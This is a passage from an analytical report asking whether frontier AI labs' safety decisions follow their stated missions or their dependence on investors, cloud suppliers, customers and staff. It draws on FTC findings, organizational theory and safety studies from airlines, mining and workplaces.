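# Predicting AI companies' safety behaviour from funding, compute and revenue dependencies

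## The question, the companies and where their money and computing come from

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several say they exist to make AI safe or to ensure that it benefits humanity. They also need enormous amounts of money and computing, and most get a good part of both from investors, cloud providers and customers who may want other things. Scholars of organizations call this resource dependence, meaning reliance on an outside party for something an organization needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Regulators, employees and customers have a practical reason to ask whether a lab's mission or its dependence on others better predicts how it will behave when safety is at stake.

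An AI company's funding terms can be in tension with its stated aim, as they were at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Willison found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) that the organization's tax filings for 2016 to 2023 described its aim as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In late 2024, OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim explains in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with no limit on investors' profits.

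OpenAI did convert in October 2025, as its backers wanted, but this is only limited evidence that their wishes drove the decision. A founder who cared only about the mission, and who believed that it needed billions of dollars of computing, might have converted too. The dependence account is that a lab's conduct follows the wishes of those who supply its money, computing and revenue, and the mission account is that it follows the safety purpose its founders state. Many decisions fit both. The useful evidence comes from discriminating cases, which are episodes in which the two accounts predict different conduct. Even then, something else may have driven the decision, such as a rival's release, a regulator, a revolt by employees, or a sincere change of mind about how dangerous the models are.

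### The companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. Microsoft was its main backer for years, and other investors have since joined. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models.

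In 2021, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its incorporation papers commit it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amazon and Google are its largest corporate backers, and much of its revenue comes from businesses.

The other large American labs rely mostly on a parent company's income or a founder's backing. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building general AI for the benefit of humanity. Google bought it in 2014 and funds most of its work from advertising. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg founded as Facebook and still controls, also funds its models from advertising, and speaks of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated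 aim of understanding the universe. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

Among the main Chinese labs, DeepSeek grew out of founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its commerce and cloud businesses. Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, relies on venture investors and Alibaba. These companies tend to describe their purpose as building general or widely available AI and say less about safety, so the mission account provides less basis for predicting their safety behaviour.

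AI companies now raise very large sums from outside investors, but even a lab the size of OpenAI cannot take its next round of funding for granted. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private at the start of December and was seeking up to $20 billion. It had sought more in September but cut its target when investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

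### Legal forms that are meant to protect a mission

Founders who worried about this pressure tried to build protection into the company itself, and three legal arrangements come up repeatedly.

A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors have a duty to its charitable purpose and may not take a share of its earnings. When a nonprofit is the parent of a business, its board controls that business, and investors can invest in it without getting a say in who runs it. OpenAI had this structure from 2019.

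Its business arm was a capped-profit company, so investors could earn up to a fixed limit and the nonprofit would receive the rest. Ebrahim puts Microsoft's limit at 100 times its initial investment of $1 billion, or $100 billion. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cite a reported figure of $92 billion. Under either figure, the cap would do little to reduce an investor's interest in growth until the company had become one of the most profitable in the world.

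A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic has had this form from the start, and OpenAI's business adopted it in 2025 while remaining under a nonprofit. The form protects directors who want to give up some profit for the public purpose, but it does not require them to do so because, as Ebrahim points out, the board decides how to weigh the interests. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, though shareholders with large enough stakes can. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value Anthropic's shares lower because of the form.

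### Four kinds of dependence, and how each could reach a safety decision

A lab can depend on equity investors, cloud and chip suppliers, paying customers and scarce staff. The best evidence about the terms of deals with investors and suppliers is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, used its legal powers to demand internal documents from all five companies. The documents run only to September 2024, and the published version leaves out many details. Readers can often tell only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, not which one.

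Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the staff's description of the deals but dismissed their discussion of future effects as speculation from a quick study of three partnerships. This is a fair warning about the effects on competition, but it does not cast doubt on the contract terms.

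**Equity investors** own part of the lab and can affect its safety decisions by voting. Shareholders who elect the directors can replace a board that keeps delaying a profitable model, and some investors negotiate a veto over particular steps. The cloud companies' stakes gave them less power than this. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. However, FTC staff found that executives of at least one cloud company could advise the lab they had invested in, and that at least one lab had to give its partner advance notice of important decisions. The staff also found that companies used such rights to varying degrees.

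An investor without votes can still attach conditions to the next payment, as in OpenAI's 2024 round. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes another example, the $30 billion that Google promised Anthropic in 2026 subject to milestones. If such a milestone depends on sales, a long delay for safety testing could cost a lab its funding even if the investor never mentions safety.

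**Cloud and chip suppliers** provide the chips and data-centre capacity ("compute") that labs use to train and run models. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. A lab with one permitted supplier can't turn to another if that supplier delivers late or gives capacity to somebody else. Both sides know this, which gives the supplier leverage in their other negotiations.

All three partnerships also reportedly committed the lab to buying billions of dollars of cloud services from its investor. FTC staff call this circular spending, since much of the investment goes back to the investor as fees. Where such a deal sets a minimum commitment, the lab must pay it over a set period whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab that delays a model for three months for safety reasons therefore loses three months of sales and still owes the cloud company. The cloud company carries less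 risk than the lab. One noted in an internal document that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself.

The term that comes closest to a safety decision concerns the timing of releases. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it offered directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Under a term like this, a lab could not try out a risky model for a few weeks only on its own service, where it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it quickly. It could still keep the model back entirely, but the term rules out some of the cautious steps between that and a release through both channels.

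Hardware can tie a lab to a supplier, as exclusive contracts do. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, over which Microsoft has contract rights, including access to its technology until 2032, with Anthropic, which has kept its technology rights and spreads its work over several makers' chips. Anthropic would still find it hard to move, because engineers tune a family of models to particular hardware. Moving the models elsewhere takes a lot of work and may make them slower, and renegotiating a contract would not change that.

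**Paying customers** supply revenue and have power because they can threaten to leave. An investor with a revenue share earns something on every sale to them, so it has a reason to prefer early and wide release even when the value of its stake stays flat. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent as of 2025. It is less clear how common such terms are. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found no widely reported revenue share between Anthropic and Amazon, while FTC staff cite press reports of one in each of the three partnerships and say that internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one. The staff had seen the documents, which counts in their favour, but the deletions make it impossible to tell which partnerships they meant.

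Customers sometimes reward caution. Nolan attributes Anthropic's popularity with businesses partly to its focus on safety, and a bank or a hospital has an obvious reason to pay for a model that is less likely to embarrass it. In such cases the dependence account and the mission account both predict careful conduct, so observing it doesn't favour either account. But buyers care about failures that would hurt them, which is a narrower concern than dangers to the public.

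**Scarce staff** can leave and take knowledge that few other people have. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the head of an AI start-up (Inflection, Character.ai and Adept respectively) in connection with a deal with that start-up. It is hard to predict whether the threat of losing staff makes a lab more or less cautious. Some researchers join a lab because of its mission and would resign if it became reckless. Many also own shares, which are worth more if the company grows. Because employees may be the ones who hold a lab to its mission, their influence needs separate treatment from that of the investors, suppliers and customers covered by the dependence account.

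The FTC's staff, who were studying competition, found that backers had several ways to influence a lab. They did not establish whether any backer had used these over a question of safety.

### What counts as safety conduct

Safety conduct means what a lab does that outsiders can observe: testing, delaying, restricting or releasing models, and keeping or changing its safety rules and governance. Most large labs have published their rules in a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. The lab typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has that ability, the lab is committed to adding stronger protections before release, or sometimes before further training. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company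 writes its own framework, runs many of the tests and can revise the text.

That last power is one reason not to measure safety by published promises, and OpenAI's tax filings give another. OpenAI added "safely" to its mission in the filing for 2022, and Willison shows that it removed the word, along with the phrase about financial return, in the filing for 2024. Ebrahim takes the deletion as a sign that profit now comes before safety. That may be so, but the 2025 restructuring also gave OpenAI's nonprofit the power to halt the release of a model, and required the directors of the business to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when making safety decisions. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counted these terms as a substantial improvement. The mission statement and the new governance terms may therefore support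 opposite conclusions about whether safety has lost ground at OpenAI.

The existence of a power to halt a release does not show that anyone will use it. Decisions that went against a lab's commercial interests, such as postponing a launch while a rival went ahead or turning down a contract, are better evidence. This evidence is incomplete because labs choose what to disclose about their internal decisions, and they have more reason to publicize a model they held back for safety than a warning they overruled.

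## What theories of organization predict

The dependence account comes from resource dependence theory, which sociologists and management scholars developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain why legally independent organizations so often do what others want. The mission account draws on a looser body of work about how founders and leaders shape an organization, and why some organizations keep to a social purpose despite financial pressure to abandon it.

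### Power as the other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group. If A needs something that B controls, B can get A to do things that A would otherwise resist. Emerson wrote this as P_BA = D_AB, meaning that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence rises with how much A wants the thing and falls with how easily A can switch to another source.

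Power in this sense is a potential, so B can have it without ever using it. An observer sees it only when B asks for something that A does not want to do. For example, an AI lab that expects its main investor to object to a delay may never propose one, which leaves no demand or refusal for a regulator or journalist to find.

Dependence between organizations is usually mutual. When one side depends more on the other, it has four ways to correct the imbalance. It can reduce its need for the resource, as a lab could by training smaller models. It can find other sources, such as a second cloud company. It can make the stronger side need more from it, for example by building a model that its partner's products rely on. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by joining with others in the same position, as labs could by agreeing on common terms.

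Emerson also described a response he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party leaves the imbalance in place but changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. Lab leaders who need money from people who want fast releases might sincerely come to believe that fast releases are safe.

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) turned these ideas into a theory of organizations. They argued that an organization depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, when the supplier has more discretion over who gets it, and when there are fewer alternatives. A resource's importance depends partly on whether the organization could keep operating without it. Electricity is a small part of most offices' spending, but few offices could work without it. For a frontier lab, compute is both a large expense and essential for training models. A cloud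 company has more discretion if it can send scarce chips to another customer than if it has promised them to the lab under an enforceable contract.

Pfeffer and Salancik also list conditions that make an organization likely to comply with a supplier's demand. Among other things, the organization must know what the supplier wants, the supplier must be able to see whether it got it, and the demand must not conflict with what other suppliers want. Investors can easily see whether a lab met a launch date, but they will find it much harder to judge how thorough its safety tests were, so a lab under pressure might keep to the date and shorten the tests. A lab whose investors want speed and whose business customers want reliability has more room to choose.

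Suppliers of critical resources may not need to make demands at all. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Nienhüser (2008) explains that Pfeffer and Salancik thought outside control worked mainly through the choice of executives. Suppliers influence who gets the top jobs, and they favour people who will protect their interests. An investor with a say in who runs a lab can leave the safety decisions to that person. Giving in to demands also has a longer-term drawback, because outsiders who see one demand succeed expect the next one to succeed too.

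### How organizations reduce their dependence

According to Davis and Cobb (2009) in *Resource Dependence Theory*, the theory advises managers who dislike being dependent to choose the least constraining arrangement that still secures what the organization needs. Adding suppliers constrains it least. Alliances and joint ventures constrain it more, and inviting a supplier onto the board trades some control for support. A merger constrains it most.

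Non-voting shares, which Anthropic issued to Amazon and Google, fall near the loose end of this range because the investor gets a share of the profits while the lab keeps the votes. They don't reduce the leverage of an investor that also supplies the lab's compute. Adding a second cloud company weakens the first one's leverage, but if both contracts contain minimum commitments, the lab may owe more in total and need revenue more urgently.

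These tactics are a problem for the dependence account. Nienhüser points out that Pfeffer and Salancik gave no systematic rule for when an organization will comply or resist. Their theory can therefore explain both a lab that obeys its investor and one that finds a second investor to avoid obeying, but it cannot predict which will happen. The dependence account is more useful because it predicts compliance. It also implies that a lab should give way less as it gains alternatives, which outsiders can check.

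### How well the theory predicts

Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, combined 157 tests of the theory. They found that organizations respond to dependence by forming ties with others, including alliances, joint ventures, mergers and board interlocks (directors who sit on both boards), and that these ties are associated with greater autonomy. The effects are small. In the accepted manuscript, which drew on 147 studies, the average correlations between dependence and forming ties range from 0.08 for alliances to 0.17 for interlocks. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures have only about 0.6 to 3 percent of their variation in common. Other leading theories of organization do about as well, but with correlations this small, knowing how dependent a lab is should change a forecast of its next decision only a little.

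These studies also measured ties, which are only loosely related to safety conduct. Two earlier studies of compliance, described in Pfeffer and Salancik's book, are more relevant. In one, Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created, and those whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more. In the other, American defence contractors that depended more on government business replied more positively to women asking about jobs, at a time when the government was pressing for equal employment. In both studies, dependence pushed firms towards a public goal because the customer wanted that goal. A lab that depends on a cautious customer could likewise become safer. However, the firms had to do little to comply in either study. The managers answered a hypothetical question, and the contractors only had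 to send a friendly letter.

Davis and Cobb also point out that the early evidence on mergers and interlocks compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms within them. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in more concentrated industries, yet American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The likely explanation is that the industry categories were very broad. Chemicals, for example, included makers of drugs, paint and perfume.

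Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) called resource dependence theory "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed how management scholars had used the theory and found some truth in the complaint. Casciaro and Piskorski thought part of the problem was that Pfeffer and Salancik had conflated power imbalance, which is the difference between two parties' dependence on each other, with mutual dependence, which is the sum. Suppose, on an invented ten-point scale, that a large AI lab's dependence on its cloud company is 9 and the cloud company's dependence on the lab is 8. The power imbalance is 1 and the mutual dependence is 17. If a small start-up's dependence is also 9 but its supplier's dependence on it is only 1, the power imbalance is 8 and the mutual dependence is 10.

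The distinction mattered in their study of mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely and imbalance made them less likely, perhaps because the stronger company preferred to keep its advantage. Drees and Heugens looked at all kinds of ties together and found that mutual dependence and imbalance had about the same effect, so the distinction may matter more for mergers than for other arrangements.

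How much a lab and its supplier depend on each other also affects how the supplier's influence would look from outside. A cloud company can credibly threaten a start-up it barely needs, but it has less reason to threaten a lab whose failure would hurt its own business. Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that joint dependence improved manufacturers' relationships with their suppliers, partly because the two sides acted together more and exchanged better information. A lab and a cloud company that need each other may settle a release date in joint planning without either threatening the other, so the absence of threats is weak evidence that a lab decides alone.

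### Founders, leaders and resistance to drift

The mission account depends on a founder's purpose lasting after the money starts coming from elsewhere. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave a reason to expect this in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), where he observed that industries tend to keep features of the period in which they began. Later scholars called this imprinting. In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik say that an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short, sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. Founding is the clearest such period, though a later upheaval can also leave an imprint.

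Founders' concern for safety could persist at a lab through hiring and routine. Founders who care about safety recruit people who agree with them, and those people choose the next recruits. The founders may also build safety testing into the release process, with its own staff and time in the schedule, which makes it harder to drop quietly than a commitment posted on the lab's website.

Early sources of money can also leave an imprint, however, so an imprint need not be noble. OpenAI began on donations and added a for-profit arm four years later. If its founding left a strong imprint, some habits of the donor-funded laboratory should have survived the change. A company that raised billions in its first years may be just as strongly imprinted with habits of fast growth. So imprinting supports the mission account only where the safety purpose shaped how people worked at the start.

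In *Upper Echelons* (1984), Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that an organization's choices reflect its current top managers. They reasoned that executives face more information than they can take in, so their experience and values affect what they notice and how they interpret it. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later added that this holds mainly where executives have discretion. Executives at AI labs seem to have it. Founders still run many of the labs, and there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so two competent leaders could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

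Pfeffer and Salancik thought that individual leaders mattered much less than this. According to Nienhüser, they relied on studies in which a change of manager or mayor explained little of what happened compared with differences in the surroundings. These studies are a serious objection to explaining ordinary performance by a leader's character. They are a weaker objection when the explanation concerns a single unusual decision by a founder, because an average over many routine successions is poor evidence about such cases. Their point about executive succession is harder to answer. If funders influence who leads a lab, the leader's values are partly a product of dependence, and conduct that follows those values is not clear evidence for the mission account. Founders whom investors cannot easily remove provide a better test.

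*The Governance of Social Enterprises* (Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair, 2014) examines mission drift, the gradual move of an organization's conduct away from its stated purpose. It distinguishes organizations whose paying customers are the people they mean to help from those that sell to one group in order to help another. In the second kind, selling more does less to advance the mission. A lab's safety purpose covers everyone, including people who will never buy its products, so revenue is only a partial guide to fulfilling it.

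Some legal arrangements might slow the drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reviews research on companies owned by charitable foundations, an arrangement more common in Europe than in the United States. These companies do fairly well financially. Separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers seems to protect the purpose, but the companies also do better when the foundation's directors feel like owners, which is hard to combine with that separation. The chapter suggests that this sense of ownership is unlikely to develop at Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the company's directors, because the trustees serve one-year terms.

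The chapter also describes a loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute the existing owners' stakes, which gives them a financial reason to keep the mission. Few investors want to lend on such terms, and a frontier lab needs far more money than those few could provide.

### The argument that labs restrained the wrong people

The chapter takes the phrase "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. If a company could earn more by polluting, a bidder who plans to pollute can offer its shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost never decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell, even if most shareholders would rather the company stayed clean. Managers who expect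 such a bid pollute first, to raise the share price and deter the bidder. Hart and Zingales suggested protecting the company by moving power from ordinary shareholders to a board or a controlling owner.

OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this. According to the chapter, it left them exposed to another group, the employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom it calls superstakeholders. Because start-ups are short of cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, they pay these people partly in shares. An employee on a plain salary or a supplier owed money wants a stable company, but someone with shares gains much more if a risky strategy succeeds and can lose no more than the stake if it fails. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a superstakeholder can also cripple the company by withholding labour or compute.

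The chapter's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A sale of their shares a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

This is a plausible account of why restraining investors is not enough, but the evidence is thin. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees would have threatened to leave whether they wanted to protect their shares, trusted Altman or thought the board had acted badly. Comparing staff with large and small holdings would help to separate these motives, but the chapter doesn't do this. It also notes that AI researchers can easily find other jobs, which strengthens any threat to resign, including threats from researchers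 who think their employer has become reckless.

An employee whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares has good reason to fear an accident that would ruin it, so shares do not always reward risk. They give employees an incentive to prevent harm to the company and to care less about harm to others. This prediction is narrower and easier to check than one of a general drift towards profit.

The chapter predicts drift at both OpenAI and Anthropic but sets no date for it, so a lab that has kept its commitments so far doesn't disprove the prediction. Particular decisions are a fairer test. If a lab accepts a large loss for safety when its employees and suppliers hold valuable shares, that counts against the argument. It would count for the argument if employees with a lot to gain pressed for a risky release and won. Both labs were private when the chapter appeared, but Anthropic listed in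 November 2026 and now has the scattered public shareholders whom Hart and Zingales had in mind.

### When a delay can tell the accounts apart

Consider a lab deciding whether to hold back a model for more safety work. It should delay if

V > R + p × F

where V is the value the lab puts on the reduced risk, R is the revenue it would lose, F is the funding it might lose and p is the probability of losing it. Payments that the lab owes its cloud company either way do not enter the sum, but they make the lost revenue harder to survive.

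The two accounts define V differently. A lab that follows its funders counts only harm to the company itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers. A lab that follows its mission also counts harm to everyone else. The table uses invented numbers to show what each lab would do in three situations.

| Situation | Lost revenue | Expected loss of funding | Total cost | Value of reduced risk to a funder-led lab | Value of reduced risk to a mission-led lab | Who delays |
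|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week delay | $20 million | 1% of $1 billion = $10 million | $30 million | $50 million | $500 million | Both |
| Three-month delay | $300 million | 20% of $5 billion = $1 billion | $1.3 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | Only the mission-led lab |
| Three-month delay while investors are deciding on a new round | $300 million | 60% of $5 billion = $3 billion | $3.3 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | Neither |

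Either lab would accept the one-week delay, so observing it gives almost no evidence about which kind of lab this is. The same is probably true of most published safety work. The three-month delay does distinguish them, because only the mission-led lab values it enough to accept it. When the funding round is at stake, even the mission-led lab releases the model, so a release under that much pressure is weaker evidence for the dependence account than it looks.

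In practice nobody outside a lab knows V, so defenders of the mission account can justify any release. They can say that the lab must have judged the risk to be small, or that a rival was about to release a similar model and waiting would have protected nobody. Either may be true. The best check is what the lab wrote before it knew what a safeguard would cost. If its safety framework said that a certain ability required a certain safeguard, the lab had already judged the safeguard worth having, so a decision to drop it after learning the cost needs an explanation.

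### Scoring a case

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mission-led lab would go through with a costly delay six times in ten and a funder-led lab once in ten. Seeing the delay then favours the mission account by six to one, so someone who began with even odds should now hold odds of six to one. Seeing the lab go ahead favours the dependence account by nine to four, which is much weaker evidence. If the delay costs little, the two labs might choose it nine and eight times in ten. Seeing it then gives a ratio close to one and should hardly change anyone's opinion.

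Real cases do not come with such numbers, so they need a rougher rule. If the wishes of a lab's funders, suppliers and customers agreed with what its stated purpose required, the case counts for neither account. If they conflicted, the case counts for the mission account if the lab acted against those wishes and lost something as a result, and for the dependence account if the lab gave up something it had earlier said safety required. The evidence is strong if the lab lost or gave up a lot, knew beforehand that it would, and no other explanation predicts the same conduct. Otherwise it is weak. Multiplying the ratios from several cases at one lab as if they were independent would be a mistake, since the same few people often made all the decisions.

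Four other factors could produce the same conduct. Competition is the hardest to separate from dependence, because investors favour labs that keep up with their rivals. Timing provides some evidence, since a lab that drops a safeguard days after a rival's launch was probably reacting to the rival. A better test is whether labs with a rich parent or founder rush as much as labs that rely on outside money. If they do, competition explains the rushing better than dependence does.

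Regulation should affect when and where labs add safeguards. A lab that adds one just before a legal deadline, and only in the countries where the law applies, is most likely obeying the law. When a government is also a customer, the same officials may be using both legal powers and buying power.

Employees leave evidence such as open letters and resignations, and it matters whether these came before or after the decision. The employees' aims also matter, because staff who force a delay may be preserving a founder's purpose, while staff who hold valuable shares and force a release fit the argument about superstakeholders.

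The remaining possibility is that a lab relaxes a rule because new tests convinced its leaders that the danger was smaller than they had feared. This explanation is most credible when the lab published the evidence before changing the rule, when researchers with no stake in the company changed their views in the same direction, and when the lab also tightens rules if evidence points to greater danger. Under Emerson's idea of cost reduction, people who depend on others can come to believe what makes the dependence easier to live with, so these checks are needed even when nobody doubts the leaders' honesty.

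## How money affects safety in other industries

Economists have studied how money affects safety at airlines, factories, mines and nursing homes, where accidents and deaths are common enough to count. Some studies measure what happens when a company runs short of cash. Others measure the effect of who owns the company, or of pressure from an outsider it relies on, such as a lender or a large customer. If companies become careless because they are short of cash, an AI lab that has just raised billions should be safer than a poor one, but raising the money could make the lab less safe if companies become careless because they have to please whoever supplied it.

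### Companies that run short of cash

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. She used the previous year's margin so that losses caused by an accident would not be mistaken for its cause. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents per departure, after allowing for flight length and other operating conditions. At the rates of the early to mid-1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

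The effect is small, and this estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline's better years with its own worse years. It is therefore unlikely to be explained just by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

The link between finances and accidents seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. She suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely. Frontier labs resemble the big airlines in their access to money, but they face much lighter inspection. If inspection kept the big airlines safe in bad years, their record gives little reason to expect the same of frontier labs.

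Later evidence suggests that the relationship between financial results and safety is not linear. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), analyzed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU's summary, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results departed from its profit goal, an accident became 7 percent less likely. One plausible explanation is that managers close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without realizing it, while managers far from the target have less to gain. Some AI funding also depends on targets, such as Google's milestones for Anthropic. If labs behave like airlines, the pressure to cut corners on safety would be strongest just short of a milestone.

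*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) also found a link between companies' finances and safety. It matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. That difference is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because a company that is borrowing more may be changing in other ways too.

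Cohn and Wardlaw's better evidence comes from three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. A temporary tax cut in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Large swings in the price of oil changed the cash available to oil producers' non-oil businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially where debts were high. The estimates imply that one standard deviation more cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent. The oil test included only 19 affected companies, but each event affected different companies, so a hidden factor is unlikely to explain all three results.

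Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly, mostly from preventing accidents. Managers find those benefits hard to measure and the spending even harder to justify to investors. Safety testing at an AI lab is vulnerable for the same reasons when it competes for staff and compute with a product that will bring in revenue next month.

### Companies with more business than they can handle

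Injuries also tend to rise in economic booms, when companies should have more money to prevent them. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a study of American metal mines and three decades of world prices for 16 metal commodities. No single mine has much influence on a world price, so a price rise is close to an experiment that suddenly increases the value of some mines' output.

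A 1 percent rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15 percent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. Inspectors also found more safety violations, including some they attributed to the employer's negligence or wilful disregard. The mines seem to have shifted effort from safety to production.

Charles and colleagues describe the effect of a higher price p on accidents A as the sum of three parts:

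dA/dp = (A_q × dq/dp) + (A_T × dT/dq × dq/dp) + (A_E × dE/dp)

Here q is output, T is safety training and E is safety equipment. A_q, A_T and A_E are the changes in the number of accidents caused by one more unit of each. When the price rises, the mine produces more and trains its workers less, because an hour in a classroom now costs more in lost sales. Both changes add accidents. But a richer mine can also buy better equipment, which prevents some. The theory cannot predict whether the first two effects will outweigh the third, but in these mines they did.

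To separate the effect of cash from the effect of the cost of slowing down, the researchers looked at mines whose parent company also owned a mine producing a different metal. When the price of the other metal rose, injuries at the first mine fell. The parent had more cash to share, but an hour of lost production at the first mine cost no more than before.

A leading AI lab in a boom is more like the mine whose own metal has become valuable. It has money for safety researchers and compute, but each week of testing before a launch costs it more in lost sales than before. It could therefore increase its safety budget every year and still shorten its tests, which could mislead outsiders who judge it by its budget. A lab funded by its parent's advertising profits has something in common with the mine that received cash from elsewhere, although it may face the same pressure if its parent is counting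 on AI for growth.

### Lenders, customers and owners

Unlike the results above, research on lenders looks at outsiders with some influence over a company's decisions. Loans often carry conditions called covenants, such as a limit on the borrower's total debt. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment, which gives it a say in how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse for rank-and-file employees after lenders gained this power, and linked the decline to pressure to cut costs. The result supports the dependence account. But a company that breaks a covenant is often in financial trouble already, so it is hard to tell whether the lender's pressure or the lack of cash made safety worse.

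Shareholders can also put pressure on a financially healthy company. Caskey and Ozel (2017), cited by Charles and colleagues, found that pressure to meet earnings expectations led to higher injury rates. An AI lab that goes public would face similar expectations.

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that these firms bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017. It measured how many short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

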